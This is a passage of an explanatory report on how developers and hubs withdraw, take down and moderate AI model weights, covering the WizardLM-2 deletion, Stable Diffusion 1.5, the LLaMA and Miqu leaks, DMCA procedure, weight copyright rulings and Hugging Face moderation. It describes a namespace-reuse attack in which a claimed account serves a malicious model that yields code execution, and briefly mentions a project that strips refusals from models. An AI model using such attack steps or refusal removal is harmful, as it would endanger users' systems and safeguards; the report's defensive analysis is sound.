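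Several people downloaded the model during those few hours and re-uploaded it to the same two sites, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported the following week. OctoAI, which ran models for paying customers, also took a copy and kept serving it under another name.

The deletion made people more curious about the model. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* described a surge of interest, with Reddit users clamoring for a model they presumed was toxic. Microsoft had said only that the toxicity test was missing, but people took this to mean the model would have failed it.

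OctoAI then arranged a test with its partner Vijil, which sent the model 9,900 prompts in nine categories. WizardLM-2 had an average pass rate of 98.33%, against 89.46% for the Mixtral model underneath it. It did worse than Mixtral only on deliberate attacks, failing two of 50 prompts while Mixtral failed none. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and a toxicity test does not measure whether a model helps with other harms, such as hacking. Still, the result suggests that the deletion prevented little toxic output, since people who wanted an uncensored model could get one with a lower pass rate from Mistral.

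Microsoft did not have this result when it acted, and removing an untested model was reasonable. It could have done so less disruptively by restricting access and leaving a note on the page that a test was under way, so people would have known where to look for the outcome.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, nearly two years after its release. By then, researchers had shown that its training data included child sexual abuse material, and people were using the model to make more. The data scientist Jeff Allen had counted over 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

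Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that nobody had actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Its explanation did not mention abuse. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public. The IEEE Spectrum article describes the removal as an apparent response to such questions. The timing makes that plausible, but Runway never confirmed it, and Hugging Face said only that it had not removed the model.

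Runway's stated reason for withdrawing the model affected what other sites could do. Its notice about old, unmaintained code gave Civitai no reason to act, and Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives. A Civitai spokesperson said the company had no knowledge of the training data and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. That position would have been harder to hold if Runway had said publicly that the model was unsafe to distribute.

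Mirrors were on Hugging Face within nine days. An account called stable-diffusion-v1-5, which describes its contents as "legacy deprecated" models, last updated its copy on September 7. The copy's listing later showed 2.36 million downloads. That figure is not directly comparable with Allen's, and both include automated requests, but much of the traffic clearly moved to the mirror.

#### What broke

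Runway's deletion also broke some software that was not loading Runway's weights. Many people keep a customized version of Stable Diffusion as a single file. Diffusers, a popular software library for running image generators, could load such a file but looked up the model's configuration on Runway's page, which was now gone. Dhruv Nair, one of the library's developers, explained that loading still worked for people with Runway's repository saved on their own machine. Others had to name a different repository that could supply the configuration. He wrote that the developers were working on a fix "ASAP", which suggests that Runway had given them little or no warning.

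Other people had to edit their code. In *Change model repo id*, hysts, a Hugging Face staff member, replaced Runway's address in one project with the mirror's. Some users could not tell what had happened. In the forum thread *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 took the "not found" error for a problem with accepting the license and asked for access. Another user replied that the repository no longer existed and recommended the mirror. There was no notice from Runway that might have explained why the model was gone.

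Companies that retire hosted models usually give warning. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI gives six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic gives 60 days, though preview models may get as little as two weeks. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) suggests that hubs publish machine-readable retirement dates so that programmers' tools could alert them early. If lack of maintenance was really Runway's reason, announcing the date months ahead would have spared people much trouble. If the reason was abuse, sudden removal was the better choice, because an announcement would have given people time to make copies.

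### Why to keep the page and the account

Deleting the whole account behind a model creates a further danger, because someone else can then register the account's name. Programs fetch a model's files from Hugging Face using the account name and the model name, as in facebook/galactica-120b. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how an attacker can exploit this.

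The attacker registers the abandoned account name, creates a model with the old model's name, and uploads files containing malicious code. Any program that still uses the old name will fetch the attacker's version. The program's owner may have seen errors while the name was vacant, and may simply be relieved that the program works again.

There may be no errors if the developer first moved the model to a new account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has to change their code. But if the developer later deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the redirection stops and the same requests go to the attacker's files.

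Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large cloud services. They looked through the Hugging Face models that Google's Vertex AI offered its customers, found several whose original accounts no longer existed, and registered one of those account names. When they deployed their replacement model through Vertex AI, it connected back to their computers and let them run commands on the machine hosting it, though only inside a closed-off environment. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

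The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google began checking daily for models whose accounts no longer existed. When the researchers published in September, they warned that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk. Programmers can protect themselves by specifying an exact version of a model, so that the request fails if someone has replaced the files, or by keeping their own copy that they have checked.

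The developer can prevent the attack by keeping the account. It can delete the weights but leave up any harmless small files and the page itself, with a notice that gives the reason, the affected versions and their hashes, and any replacement. The Diffusers users who had their own model files needed only the configuration from Runway's page, so their software would probably have kept working if Runway had removed only the weights.

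### Estimating what withdrawal prevents

A rough calculation can help a developer decide whether deleting the files is worth these costs:

*downloads prevented = expected further downloads × share using the official page × share who will not find a mirror*

The first figure should count people, not requests to the server. The second may be well below 100% for a popular model with many converted versions on other pages. The third includes people who don't look for a mirror as well as those who look but don't find one.

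All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Expected further downloads | Share using the official page | Share who will not find a mirror | Downloads prevented | Existing holders, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known model, deleted on its first day | 20,000 | 90% | 90% | 16,200 | 500 |
| Well-known model, deleted after a month | 100,000 | 70% | 60% | 42,000 | 50,000 |
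| Very popular model, deleted after two years | 1,000,000 | 40% | 10% | 40,000 | 3,000,000 |

Deletion prevents 81% of further downloads in the first case, 42% in the second and 4% in the third. Much of the difference comes from how soon after release the developer deletes the files, because a model that has been public for two years has mirrors that are well known in the field. Deletion does not change the number of existing holders in any of the cases.

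Publicity reduces the benefit of deletion. Suppose that news of the deletion leads 50,000 more people to look for the well-known model, and half of them find a mirror. Those 25,000 extra downloads reduce the net number prevented from 42,000 to 17,000. If more than 84,000 people went looking and half found a mirror, the deletion would increase total downloads. A quiet removal with a plain, accurate notice is therefore likely to prevent more downloads than a dramatic one.

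The people deletion stops are also less dangerous than average. Bengio and colleagues expect removal to hinder casual malicious users much more than motivated ones. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 expected downloaders of the well-known model are determined to misuse it. If 70% of them would have used the official page, and only 10% of those would fail to find a mirror, deletion would stop 70 of the 1,000. It would prevent 42% of all further downloads but only 7% of those by people determined to misuse the model.

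The developer can prevent more downloads by making mirrors harder to find, which requires cooperation from the sites that host them. If the share of people who cannot find a mirror rose from 60% to 80%, deleting the well-known model would prevent 56,000 downloads instead of 42,000.

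## Asking other hosts to remove leaked weights

A developer that wants copies removed from other people's sites has to ask the hosts. In the United States it usually sends a copyright notice, because the law gives hosts a strong reason to act on one. Meta did this in 2023 after its LLaMA language models leaked. The case shows that a single notice can remove many copies, but that removing them does little to limit access once the files are on a torrent.

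### How LLaMA leaked

On February 24, 2023, Meta began offering researchers LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, applicants from research institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations had to accept a noncommercial license. Meta approved applicants case by case and sent them a download link.

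On Friday, March 3, somebody posted a torrent of all four models on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that several torrents were soon circulating and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

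Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described what happened next in an interview he posted under his username, shawwn (2023). He had started downloading the torrent, which would take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found the leaker's personal download link. It still worked, and he used it to download the weights directly from Meta's servers within about half an hour. He announced this on Twitter, and Meta closed the link within two hours.

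Presser then copied the weights to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, which doesn't charge for downloads. Most services do, so sharing files this large with many people could have cost him thousands of dollars. The copying took about 90 minutes. His GitHub repository, *shawwn/llama-dl*, offered a short script that downloaded all 219 gigabytes from R2.

The mirror also helped the torrent. Torrent software checks files by their hashes, and Presser's files were identical to the leaked ones, so anyone who downloaded them from R2 could immediately share them through the torrent.

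Meta could probably have found out who leaked the models. Presser assumed that the company kept a record of every personal link and only had to look up the one in the torrent. Meta could then have taken action against the leaker, but that would not have affected the copies.

People soon uploaded the weights to Hugging Face and GitHub, and Meta sent takedown requests. Its best-known request is a copyright notice to GitHub dated March 20, 17 days after the torrent appeared.

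### How a US copyright notice works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, protects websites from liability when their users upload infringing material, provided the sites follow a set procedure for complaints. The protection is valuable, since damages can reach $150,000 for a single claim. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* describes the procedure in detail:

1. The copyright owner checks that it owns the work and that the use is neither licensed nor lawful for some other reason, such as fair use. It then sends GitHub a notice identifying the work and the repository, under penalty of perjury.
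2. GitHub checks that the notice meets the formal requirements, publishes it with personal details removed, and sends the user a link. If the complaint is about everything in the repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it is about only some of the files, the user gets about one business day to change or delete them.
3. The user can send a counter-notice saying that GitHub disabled the material because of a mistake or misidentification. GitHub passes this on to the owner.
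4. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to sue the user and send GitHub a copy of the complaint. If it doesn't, GitHub restores the material.

GitHub leaves it to the two sides and, if necessary, a court to decide who is right. This makes the first removal quick, but the owner has to be willing to sue if the user objects.

According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, a person who knowingly makes a materially false claim of infringement may have to pay damages. GitHub also advises owners to try contacting the user first. That can be worth doing when somebody has uploaded a file without realizing it was leaked, but it was unlikely to work with Presser, who had just rebuilt a download that Meta had shut off.

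### One notice and 403 repositories

A contractor called OpSec Online sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). It identified the copyrighted work as LLaMA and listed one address, Presser's llama-dl repository. GitHub disabled 403 repositories in response.

The other 402 were forks, which are copies of a repository that users make in their own accounts. GitHub normally leaves forks up unless the copyright owner lists them, because their users may have changed them or may have a legal right to them. But if a repository belongs to a network of more than 100 repositories, the owner can instead state that it has reviewed a representative number of forks and believes that all or most infringe to the same extent as the original. OpSec included that statement almost word for word, so neither it nor GitHub had to review each of the 403 repositories.

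None of this removed any weights from the internet. Llama-dl contained a script for downloading the weights, which were stored on Cloudflare R2. US law allows notices against links to infringing material, so Meta had some basis for targeting the script. But anyone with a saved copy could keep using it as long as the files stayed on R2. Meta would have done better to send a notice to Cloudflare, though Presser could have moved the files again.

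GitHub later restored Presser's repository. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarized a Business Insider report, the affected user had sent a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action.

This table shows who could have removed each kind of copy and what happened to it.

| Where people could get LLaMA | Who could remove it | What happened |
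|---|---|---|
| The leaked link to Meta's servers | Meta | Meta closed it within two hours of Presser's announcement |
| Llama-dl and its forks | GitHub | GitHub disabled 403 repositories and later restored llama-dl |
| The files on R2 | Cloudflare or Presser | The notice to GitHub did not apply to them |
| Copies on Hugging Face | Hugging Face or the uploader | Meta requested removal, but the original models are on the hub again |
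| Other websites | Each site's operator | At least one independent server had its own copy of llama-dl |
| Torrents | Each person sharing the files | No single operator could stop them |
| Private disks | Each holder | Meta did not know who most of the holders were |

Notices have to be repeated to each host. For example, an independent server hosts a mirror of shawwn's *llama-dl*, and its operator had no obligation to act on a notice addressed to GitHub. Meta would have had to find the server, work out who ran it and write to them separately. If the operator were outside the United States, the DMCA might not apply.

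Torrents are even harder to remove, because taking down a web page that links to one doesn't stop people from sharing the files. The link is only a short line of text that anyone can repost elsewhere. An owner can pursue the people sharing the files one at a time through their internet addresses, but new people can join faster than lawyers can send notices. When copies are on private disks, the owner usually has no one to send a notice to.

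Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) similarly argues that the European Union's 2019 copyright directive was based on the assumption that people would share material mainly through a few large platforms, and that there is no easy way to police models people run on their own computers.

The original LLaMA weights are also still easy to find on Hugging Face, despite Meta's requests to the platform in 2023. A page called *llama 65b* offers the largest model, with a notice that it is only for people whom Meta has already approved and who have lost their copy or had trouble converting it. The page showed 8,166 downloads in a month, some of which were probably automated. Another page, TheBloke's *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*, offers a compressed version for personal computers.

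#### The risk of removing too much

A takedown notice that covers a whole network of repositories can affect people who have done nothing wrong. After source code for its programming tool Claude Code leaked, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice listing the repository with the leaked code and 96 forks. GitHub took down many more, and programmers who had not shared any of the leaked code complained that they had lost their repositories. Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removals to the addresses it had listed, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the wider takedowns were "not intentional", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

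That leak involved program code, which copyright clearly covers, so Anthropic had a stronger legal claim than Meta had. Its mistake is still relevant to weights, because derivatives of a popular model can be unrelated to the incident. An owner that asks hosts to remove everything connected with a file will probably include some of these derivatives by mistake and have to apologize.

Hosts also handle so many notices that they can't examine each one closely. GitHub removed a record 47,228 projects in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The same article reports that a US Supreme Court ruling, Cox v. Sony, has given platforms more freedom to side with developers against copyright owners. If GitHub does so, it may cooperate less with owners whose claims are doubtful than it did in 2023.

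### What people built, and the misuse they feared

People adapted LLaMA to run on cheaper hardware within weeks. One user ran the largest model on a single data-center processor, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook. Presser found that Meta's sample code used poor settings, which had led many people to dismiss the model. He fixed the settings within days of the leak and then thought LLaMA came close to OpenAI's GPT-3.

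Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They did not publish Alpaca's weights at first because they wanted to discuss this with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that conscientious researchers were respecting Meta's terms while bad actors could use the leaked files as they liked. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution made a similar point to CyberScoop, saying Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model that was fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

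Takedown notices make this imbalance worse. They have the most effect on universities and companies, which have names, addresses and lawyers, and the least on anonymous users. That may suit an owner mainly concerned about competitors selling its model, but it is much less helpful to an owner worried about fraud.

Fraud was one of the main worries at the time. CyberScoop judged that LLaMA could easily be used to produce spam and disinformation, and that with fine-tuning it might help people write malware or build explosives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each widely circulated model gave people another chance to discover a dangerous ability.

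On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They expected spammers and cybercriminals to adopt LLaMA and accused Meta of doing no meaningful risk assessment. They asked what the company had done to track the model's distribution and misuse, and asked for copies of any takedown notices.

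By then the model had been in circulation for three months, and the senators could cite few examples of misuse. People had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. The senators also mentioned Alpaca, but its makers had taken down their demo because it gave false and troubling answers and cost too much to run, not because criminals had abused it. Programmer Alfredo Ortega had turned LLaMA into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, and its users got it to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so that case may not have depended on the leak.

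The predicted wave of crime had not shown up in public by June. Presser had expected this, recalling that people had also called the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 dangerous and that four years later no one cared about it. But the lack of examples is fairly weak evidence, because no one can tell from a scam email which model wrote it, and a model on somebody's own computer sends no records to anyone. The takedowns don't explain the lack of examples either, since anyone who wanted the weights could get them throughout those months.

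On July 18, 2023, Meta released Llama 2, this time under a license that allowed most commercial use. On its *Llama 2* page, Meta said the model was for individuals and "businesses of all sizes" as well as researchers. The leak may not have caused the change, since Meta's chief AI scientist had already described open models as key to the company's commercial success. But the release did more than the notices had to make the leaked files unimportant, because most people had little reason to look for an unauthorized copy of the old model when they could use a better one with permission.

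### Whether anyone owns the copyright in weights

Meta's notice depended on the assumption that model weights can be copyrighted, which no US court had tested. US copyright protects original expression by human authors. A developer chooses the training data, the model's structure and the training settings, but a program calculates the weights, and no human chooses the individual values.

A developer could reply that those choices are creative, and that the weights are the result of them. Courts do protect a collection of facts if somebody selected or arranged it in an original way. But this argument is weak because the choices don't determine the weights. A developer who made the same choices twice could still get two different files, because training starts from random numbers. That makes the weights look more like the output of a process than like something a person wrote.

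If Meta had sued Presser, a court might have ruled on whether anyone can own a copyright in model weights, though perhaps not in Meta's favor. A ruling that nobody can would have weakened the license on every model Meta released afterward. Letting one script go back online avoided that risk and did little harm by comparison, although Meta never gave this as its reason.

Meta's later licenses rely on more than copyright. The Llama 4 license, quoted in the forum thread *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, gives users permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights". If there turned out to be no copyright, Meta could still argue that people who accepted the license had made a contract with it.

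A contract is of limited use after a leak. Meta could have enforced its terms against the researcher who shared the download, but strangers who got the torrent had never agreed to them. Trade secret law may help in the first hours, before many people have the file, but it becomes harder to rely on as the secret spreads. GitHub's copyright procedure does not cover contract or trade secret claims, so an owner without a copyright claim would have to rely on the host's own rules or get a court order.

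The doubt about copyright matters less when an owner first sends a notice, because GitHub mostly checks whether the notice is in the proper form. Even if the user objects, the material stays down for at least 10 days, and if nobody objects, it can stay down indefinitely. Removal helps most right after a leak, but LLaMA had been public for more than two weeks when Meta sent its notice.

### When weights contain someone else's work

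A second copyright question is whether weights count as copies of works in the training data, since models sometimes memorize parts of that data and can reproduce them. If weights do count as copies, a photographer or songwriter could ask hosts to remove a model even though its developer wants it to stay up. The developer's own copyright claim would also be weaker, because US law doesn't protect any part of a work that uses other people's material unlawfully.

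In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different answers within a week of each other.

In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in January 2023, saying that the company had trained the model's first version on 12 million photos, videos and illustrations from Getty's websites. Late in the trial Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, according to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2026).

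The High Court rejected this on November 4. It accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy, and Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce any of Getty's works. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the model was not an infringing copy merely because Stability had copied the photos during training.

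In December a judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software in general (Tobitt, 2025). The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), so the High Court's ruling may not be final.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI because its models could reproduce lyrics by GEMA's members. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorizing the lyrics in a model and giving them to a user were separate acts of reproduction. EU law allows some copying for automated analysis of text and data, but the court held that this exception covered only preparing the training data, not training the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim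 against OpenAI*).

According to a commentary by Taylor Wessing (2025), it was enough for the Munich judges that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters and that users could get them out without trick prompts; the judges did not think they needed to know exactly how a model memorizes something. OpenAI decided to appeal. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on this point.

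The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* called the two rulings directly contradictory. They do describe weights differently, but the facts also differed. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics, while the London court found that the model before it did not contain the photos. Someone could accept both results by treating weights as a copy of only the works they have memorized. A host would then have to test whether a particular model can reproduce a particular work, since it couldn't tell from a notice.

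The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of its advocates general, advised it on a case that a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, had brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. The case was the court's first on generative AI, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar discussed the trained model itself but advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The judges do not have to follow his advice.

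American courts have not answered the question either. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* reports that several authors sued Meta in 2023, claiming among other things that LLaMA itself was an unauthorized adaptation of their books. That November, a judge dismissed the version of this claim brought by the novelist Michael Chabon and others, finding no plausible theory in it, according to Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The court later decided the Kadrey case in Meta's favor, looking mainly at whether the authors had shown harm to the market for their books. Taylor Wessing notes that the court did not analyze whether the weights were copies.

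For now, a host that receives a copyright complaint about weights can't be sure whether the developer owns them or whether they infringe someone else's rights. Most hosts will probably remove the files first, as GitHub did, and then wait for objections.

### Mistral's response to the Miqu leak

In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that early tests by users suggested it was at least as good as Mixtral, the best open-weight model from the French company Mistral. People began to suspect it came from Mistral.

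Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. In a comment on the Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the uploader "might consider attribution" but didn't ask for the files to be removed, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

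Joking about the leak was a sensible response for Mistral, and it got Mensch credit for a model that people admired. The model was out of date, and Mensch hinted in the same message that better ones were coming. A takedown would have brought the leak more attention without removing the copies people already had. Mistral would also have had to claim rights in a model it had built from Meta's weights, an even less certain claim than Meta's over LLaMA.

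Some users were uneasy about this, and one opened a report called *Ethical issue(s)* on the model's Hugging Face page to ask whether the hub should host leaked files. Someone replied that trying to chase the model down would be like herding cats, and that leaving it up was a statement in favor of open access.

Mensch's comment requested attribution but did not grant a license. Hobbyists could reasonably conclude that Mistral would leave them alone, but a company that wanted to build a product on Miqu still had no clear permission. Mistral could have fixed this by publishing the model officially with a license and a description of its faults.

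The same approach would be a bad idea for a model whose owner thought it was dangerous. Attribution doesn't limit misuse, and other hosts would take a friendly comment from the chief executive to mean that they needn't remove their copies. The owner should send removal notices within hours, starting with the sites where the weights are easiest to download. It should also meet any duty to report the theft.

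### A notice to one publisher in 2026

Meta was still sending legal notices about its models in 2026. The one that drew attention that May went to Heretic, a project that makes software for removing refusals from language models, and concerned derivatives of openly released Llama models, not a leak. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarizes a Reddit post, the project deleted every Llama derivative from the repositories it controlled.

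This was a more complete result than Meta had got from GitHub in 2023. Heretic's leader ran a public project under a stable username and evidently preferred deleting the models to fighting Meta's lawyers. But the project could delete only its own copies. It responded to the notice by setting up a mirror on Codeberg, a code-sharing site based in Germany, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single host.

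## How model hubs decide what to remove

A hub that receives a copyright notice can largely follow a legal procedure without judging the files. But many complaints about models aren't about copyright. If someone reports that a model makes sexual images of a real woman or helps people write malicious software, the hub has to apply its own rules and work out what the model is for. Hugging Face has to do this on a site that held over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million demos in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a report by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

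### From a report to a decision

Anyone signed in to Hugging Face can report a model, dataset or demo from a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the person chooses a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. The uploader can reply there and other users can add evidence.

A Hugging Face spokesperson recommended reporting models either in a public discussion or by email to the company's safety team, according to the news site Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A public discussion is a bad place for a woman to report a model of herself, since she would have to describe the abuse to strangers and point them to the file.

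Staff then need a rule that the upload breaks. Hugging Face's content policy, as Transformer quotes it, forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. The policy also covers content designed to gain unauthorized access to computers or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms.

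Uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" before publishing anything to minimize the risk that people could use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, as ConductAtlas quotes the policy. Hugging Face changed its terms after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about models on the hub. The company must now enforce the terms when it learns of a breach, or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The uploaders' duty should make some cases easier to decide, because staff can ask what precautions an uploader took without having to prove intent.

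#### What counts as evidence

Content rules are easier to apply to images than to models. A sexual image of a real person who did not consent to it breaks the policy, but a model that can produce such an image may also produce many harmless ones. Staff therefore have to decide whether the model itself breaks the policy or only some uses of it do.

GitHub bans projects that are designed to make such images or that encourage making them, and it judges each project in context, including how the owner has configured and marketed it. The obvious evidence is the project's file names, descriptions and sample images. An uploader can easily remove much of this evidence without altering the model, for example by replacing an explicit name with a dull one.

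Staff could check many complaints by running the model and looking at its output, although this takes much longer than reading the model's page. If the complaint is that a model produces sexual images of children, generating a test image could itself be a crime.

Staff sometimes leave the uploader to fix the problem. In *🚩 Report*, Hugging Face employee no-mad told the owner of a demo that the company had flagged it after a private report about images in its gallery. The owner could still open and edit the demo, and could have it reinstated by cleaning up the gallery or adding safeguards and then replying. In another case, after several complaints but before taking any action, no-mad asked the owner to prevent illegal uploads and suggested that the demo stop storing every picture it made. This approach suits an owner who runs a general image tool and hasn't watched what people do with it,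 but it makes no sense for someone who built the tool to produce abusive images.

#### The available responses

Hugging Face has options besides keeping or deleting a model, and they differ a good deal in how much they limit access. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the current list, which ranges from asking for changes to closing an account. Hugging Face's 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also mentions asking the owner to gate a high-risk model or make it private.

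| Response | Effect on visitors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for changes | None until the uploader acts | A hostile uploader gets a warning and time to make copies |
| Add an adult-content label | They see a warning and can click past it | People looking for sexual content are not put off |
| Lower the ranking | They no longer come across the model in trending lists and feeds | Links from other sites still work |
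| Request gating | They have to accept conditions or ask for approval | The uploader usually decides whom to approve |
| Request that it be private | They lose access | The uploader can publish the same file elsewhere |
| Disable or remove it | They can't download it from that page | Existing holders keep their copies |
| Suspend the account | They lose everything the account offered | Harmless uploads go too, and the person may open another account |

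According to ConductAtlas, an uploader who disagrees with a decision can email Hugging Face with arguments and evidence, or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. The company still has the stronger position because, as ConductAtlas reads its terms, it can remove any content for any reason it considers a concern.

Outsiders have little information about how often Hugging Face uses each response. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan, its ranking member, asked how many demos and other tools the company had found capable of making nonconsensual intimate images, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. A single total of removals, like the one GitHub gives for copyright, would be less useful than knowing how many reports arrived, how long each took, and how many led only to a label.

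After removing a file, a hub can save its hash and block uploads of identical copies. This takes little work, and staff don't have to judge again what the model is for. It fails if someone changes the file before uploading it, because the changed file has a different hash.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face tried several of these responses in quick succession in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned the open-weight language model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from Politically Incorrect, a 4chan board known for racism and other abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan, used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board, and published the weights on Hugging Face.

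Hugging Face left the model up at first. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, wrote on the model's page that he considered the experiment on 4chan inappropriate, but that researchers could learn from comparing the model with others. The page had warnings, and the company turned off the feature that let visitors try the model in their browser. It then decided to gate the model, and within days disabled downloads altogether. The page carried a notice that using the model to generate hate speech, spam or harassment was misuse.

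Critics objected to Kilcher's use of the model as well as to its hosting. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, argued that he had experimented on people without their consent or any ethical review. Several hundred researchers signed a letter condemning the deployment. Kilcher described the bots as a prank and said nobody had shown that they harmed anyone. The model also had some research value. It scored better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, though this result probably reflects the test's limitations more than the model's truthfulness.

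The bots had already posted their messages, so disabling the download could only make it harder for other people to run more of them. Gating might have achieved most of that while letting researchers keep using the model, but someone would have had to check the applicants, and Kilcher was a poor choice for that job. Copies soon appeared on other sites anyway. Hugging Face had good reason to stop distributing the model, but its decision probably stopped only people with a passing interest.

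### Models made to imitate real people

GPT-4chan was a single model that was well known in the field. Models that imitate real people are much more work for hubs, because there are tens of thousands of them and few attract attention.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 public models made to imitate identifiable people, mainly on Civitai. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an image generator to draw a particular person or style. People had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

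Hawkins and colleagues found most of the imitation models they counted by collecting every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", a tag uploaders used almost exclusively for photorealistic imitations. They also hand-labeled 15,349 models from two popular families of image generator on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of 2,000 imitation models they examined more closely, 96% were of women, with no sign that any of them had agreed.

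For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images. They inferred sexual purposes from the models' names, tags and descriptions, such as a "porn" tag on a model of a real person. Their count of 35,000 therefore covers models that imitate people, whether or not anyone used them to make sexual images. Many uploaders advertised that use, although Civitai banned sexually explicit images of identifiable people. The ban applied to the images, and Civitai still allowed models that could make them.

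#### Civitai's ban

Civitai closed this gap in May 2025 by banning all models of real people. According to 404 Media, it did so under pressure from card payment processors, which did not want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. The processors probably got a broad ban when years of complaints and press reports had not because losing the ability to take card payments could threaten a hub's whole business, while a victim's complaint might only lead it to remove one model.

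A complete ban on models that imitate real people is easier to enforce than a ban limited to sexual purposes. Staff only have to recognize that a model imitates a real person, and the uploader can't keep it online by deleting an explicit description. But a complete ban also removes models that nobody would call abusive. Two of the deleted models imitated Vladimir Putin, and people might have used them for political satire.

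Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich that 404 Media drew on. This is more than Hawkins and colleagues had counted, perhaps because people kept uploading models and did not tag them all. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before deleting the models. During that time, users organized to save them and shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

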